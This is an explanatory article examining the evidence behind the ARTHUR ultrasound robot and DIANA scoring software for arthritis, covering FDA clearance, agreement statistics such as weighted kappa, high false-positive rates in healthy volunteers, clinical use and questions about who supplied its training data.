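The patient spreads gel on one hand and lays the hand on a touchscreen. A 3D camera maps the hand, and software locates the joints. According to MedicalExpo e-Magazine's *Fully Automated Robot Scans and Diagnoses Arthritis*, the arm then lands on a joint and moves slightly around it to find the best angle. It scans the wrist and ten finger joints of each hand. ROPCA's chief executive, Johannes Schaeferhoff, says in Innovation Origins' *Fully automated robot diagnoses arthritis* that software also checks each image and asks the patient to repeat the scan of a joint if something is missing.

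### Did ARTHUR learn its movements from people?

Public accounts of ARTHUR don't make clear whether it learned to scan by imitation or was programmed. *ROPCA Ultrasound*, the University of Southern Denmark's description of the original research project, says the researchers hoped to give the robot "the natural motion of the human operator", which suggests imitation. Schaeferhoff has said that his team "taught the robot how to perform the scans", but he didn't say how. But *Ultrasound robot ready for arthritis patients, thanks to Danish researchers*, a 2022 university press release by Callesen, says the arm scans "based on set standards", which sounds more like programming.

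ROPCA's US patent application suggests the same. The claims that the patent examiner discusses in Prosecution Insights' *Robotic System for Performing an Ultrasound Scan* describe a controller that detects the hand and moves the probe to a first scanning position, in one version using a depth map. But patent claims set out what a company wants to protect, and the product may work differently.

My best reading of this would be an inference, namely that learned image recognition finds the joint and written rules move the arm.

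ARTHUR shows what evidence regulators and hospitals accept for a robot that scans by itself, but not what a robot learns from its demonstrators.

### Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

The FDA cleared ARTHUR as "substantially equivalent" on 18 June 2026, according to record K260190 in its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database. ARTHUR is in class II, the middle of three risk classes, according to Innolitics' *ARTHUR (K260190)* (2026). The FDA cleared DIANA separately on 24 July, as image-processing software.

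For 510(k) clearance, a company compares its device with a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the company must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. In a 2026 clearance letter for an unrelated surgical device, the FDA limits its finding of equivalence to the uses stated in the application.

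The test is therefore relative. The regulation covering ARTHUR describes a machine that sends sound into the body and times the echoes, along with its accessories. Equivalence to such a machine would not by itself show that a robot scans as well as a sonographer, because a conventional machine relies on a person to hold the probe and notice mistakes.

According to DI Europe's *FDA Clears ROPCA's Automated Ultrasound Robot and AI Software*, ARTHUR is an accessory to FDA-cleared ultrasound machines, intended for adults whom doctors are investigating or monitoring for diseases of the muscles, bones and joints. Trained healthcare professionals must operate or supervise it in a healthcare facility. In its announcement, carried in Imaging Technology News' *Danish Firm Receives FDA Clearance for Ultrasound Robot, AI Software* (2026), ROPCA calls the robot "fully autonomous" but also mentions professional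 supervision.

Neither clearance includes a pre-approved plan for software changes, so a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness would need a new application. The database entries contain no test results, but several research groups have published their own, which differ considerably.

### Thirty patients, two robot scans and a rheumatologist

In *Automated ultrasound system ARTHUR V.2.0*, Frederiksen, Hammer and colleagues (2025) tested the robot on 30 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. ARTHUR scanned 22 joints in each patient twice in a row, and a rheumatologist who did not know the robot's results examined the same joints. A second assessor scored them independently. "Same category" in the table means that both scores were in the healthy range or both were in the diseased range.

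| DIANA's scores compared with | Sign | Same score | Within one point | Same category | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's other scan | Thickening | 63.0% | 93.0% | 90.5% | 0.54 |
| Robot's other scan | Blood flow | 74.8% | 93.7% | 88.1% | 0.49 |
| Rheumatologist | Thickening | 57.9% | 92.9% | 87.3% | 0.38 |
| Rheumatologist | Blood flow | 77.3% | 94.2% | 91.2% | 0.44 |
| Second assessor | Thickening | 49.0% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 0.39 |
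| Second assessor | Blood flow | 62.6% | 94.4% | 88.1% | 0.48 |

The percentages look much better than the kappas because most joints are healthy or nearly so, and two examiners who both give low scores will often agree by luck. Weighted kappa corrects for this and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With the simplest (linear) weights it is

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average gap between the paired scores}}{\text{average gap if the same scores were paired at random}}$$

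Suppose a doctor and two robots score the same ten joints.

| | Doctor | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joints 1–7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Joint 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Joint 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Both robots match the doctor on eight of ten joints. On each of the other two, robot A differs from the doctor by one point and robot B by two, so their average gaps over all ten joints are 0.2 and 0.4. Pairing the scores at random would give an average gap of 0.5 for either robot, so the kappas are 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B. A robot that scored every joint 0 would also match the doctor on eight joints, but its kappa would be 0.

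Repeatability was only moderate. DIANA always gives the same image the same score, so the images must have differed for the 37% of joints whose thickening score changed on the second scan. The probe may have landed at a slightly different angle, or the patient may have moved.

ARTHUR also failed to scan 96 of the 660 joints, about three per patient, and the agreement figures exclude those joints. The patients had lived with the disease for 11 years on average, according to The Hospitalist, and long-standing arthritis can deform the hands.

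### What agreement with one expert proves

A kappa of 0.38 is similar to the agreement between experts. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence model compared with multiple human experts* (Weber, Terslev and colleagues, 2026), five rheumatologists who teach ultrasound scored 1,280 images for thickening. One expert gave 67% of the images a score of 0, while another gave that score to 25%. Each expert's kappa with the others was between 0.36 and 0.47, and DIANA's average kappa with the experts was 0.39. For blood flow, the experts' kappas were between 0.69 and 0.74, and DIANA's was 0.61.

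DIANA's thickening scores therefore agree with the experts' about as well as some experts agree with their colleagues, but this doesn't show that the scores are accurate. Suppose each joint is either healthy or diseased, and an expert is right 80% of the time. A perfect robot would agree with that expert on 80% of joints, while a robot that copied the expert, including the mistakes, would agree on 100% but be right on only 80%. Ranking robots by their agreement with one expert would therefore place the copy above the perfect robot.

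Agreement within one point is even weaker evidence. Only 5% of the images had a majority score of 3, so a program that gave every image a 1 would come within one point of the majority 95% of the time. DIANA came within one point of the individual experts 91% of the time on average.

The results also depend on which assessment is used as the reference. The Hospitalist reports that in an earlier presentation of the 30-patient study, the researchers used whichever image showed the most disease activity. If the robot wrongly scores a healthy joint as 2 and the rheumatologist correctly scores it as 0, this rule counts the rheumatologist as wrong. The published version uses the rheumatologist's assessment as the reference.

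Weber and colleagues' test also provides little evidence about the robot, since experienced sonographers took the images. Two of the researchers own shares in ROPCA and a third works there full-time. One of the shareholders, ROPCA's co-founder Søren Andreas Just, helped check the image quality and was one of the five experts.

### Healthy hands that scored high twice

A trial in Copenhagen included people without arthritis. Ammitzbøll-Danielsen, Østergaard and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic performance and reliability of robotic ultrasonography and artificial intelligence-driven synovitis assessment*, compared 29 patients with 20 healthy hospital staff, using an older version of ARTHUR. They added up each person's thickening scores to give a total out of 66.

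| Median total score | First robot scan | Second robot scan | Rheumatologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 16.5 | 16 | 3 |
| Patients | 18 | 19 | 10 |

The robot's two totals for healthy people were close together, and both were more than five times the rheumatologist's. Averaging the two scans would hardly reduce the error, because both scans share it. Averaging demonstrations has the same limitation when all the demonstrators press too hard.

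The researchers counted a person as having arthritis on ultrasound if at least one joint passed a threshold. By that rule, the first robot scan correctly identified one of the 20 healthy people as free of arthritis, and the second identified none. The rheumatologist correctly identified 19, helped by knowing who was healthy.

The published sensitivity of the first robot scan, 60%, does not fit the other results. An accuracy of 59% means that the robot classified 29 of the 49 people correctly. Only one of those 29 people was healthy, so the robot must have flagged 28 of the 29 patients, a sensitivity of 97%. Sensitivity was this high because the robot flagged 47 of the 49 people. The published 60% matches the share of positive results that were correct (28 of 47).

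Part of the problem is the number of joints. In Weber and colleagues' test, DIANA correctly classified about 90% of the images without significant thickening. If its errors were independent, a healthy person would have no false alarms across all 22 joints only $0.904^{22} \approx 11\%$ of the time. A system can therefore classify individual joints well and still be nearly useless for deciding who has arthritis.

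Ammitzbøll-Danielsen and colleagues also found that the images had a lower gain (a brightness setting) than in the company's own tests. People mostly couldn't see the difference, but DIANA cannot adjust for it, and the researchers think it may have raised the scores. They concluded that these versions were "not yet ready for implementation in daily clinical practice". The 30-patient study tested a newer version of ARTHUR but included no healthy people, so it can't show whether that version would correctly score them as healthy.

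### In the clinic

Sander, Ormeloh and colleagues (2025), in *Automated, Artificial Intelligence-supported Sonographic Examination of the Hands*, used the system on 500 patients in Düsseldorf over 12 weeks. The images showed the joint structures well or very well in 91% of joints, but deformed hands and fingers that would not straighten were harder to image. A rheumatologist corrected DIANA's inflammation score by two points or more in fewer than 5% of joints. At 20 joints per patient, a rate near 5% would mean about one such correction per patient. The team concluded that experienced examiners must continue to check the results.

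Patients seem to tolerate the scan well. In *Ultrasound joint examination by an automated system versus by a rheumatologist*, 25 people had both kinds of examination, and Physician's Weekly reports no difference in pain and no safety problems.

ARTHUR is slower than ROPCA first suggested. The company told Euronews (2022) that a scan takes about 12 minutes and that the robot can scan up to four patients an hour. In the Copenhagen trial, the median scan took 18 minutes 50 seconds, which allows three patients an hour with no time between them, and a nurse helped with every scan. The rheumatologist took 12 minutes, plus two or three minutes to enter the scores.

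ROPCA says ARTHUR has performed more than 5,400 scans in six European countries, covering 83,500 joints. These figures show that hospitals are using the robot, but they don't measure how often its results are right. In *ARTHUR ultrasound scan*, a leaflet for patients in England, Royal Berkshire NHS Foundation Trust nevertheless promises a quick and accurate assessment.

### The people behind the data

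The FDA's database entries for ARTHUR and DIANA list the applicant, dates, regulation and product codes. They don't include who supplied or labelled the training data, so they don't show whether the FDA asked. Weber and colleagues report that experienced sonographers took DIANA's training images and expert rheumatologists labelled them. The accounts of ARTHUR's movements quoted earlier don't describe a demonstrator.

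A reviewer assessing a robot that learns by imitation would have good reason to ask how many people demonstrated, how qualified they were and how much they differed, since each recorded movement serves as the label for the sensor data from that moment. The answers would be harder to get than for images. Weber and colleagues could measure disagreement between experts by sending them all the same images, but a company would need several sonographers to scan the same volunteers, which few of the robot studies described earlier did.
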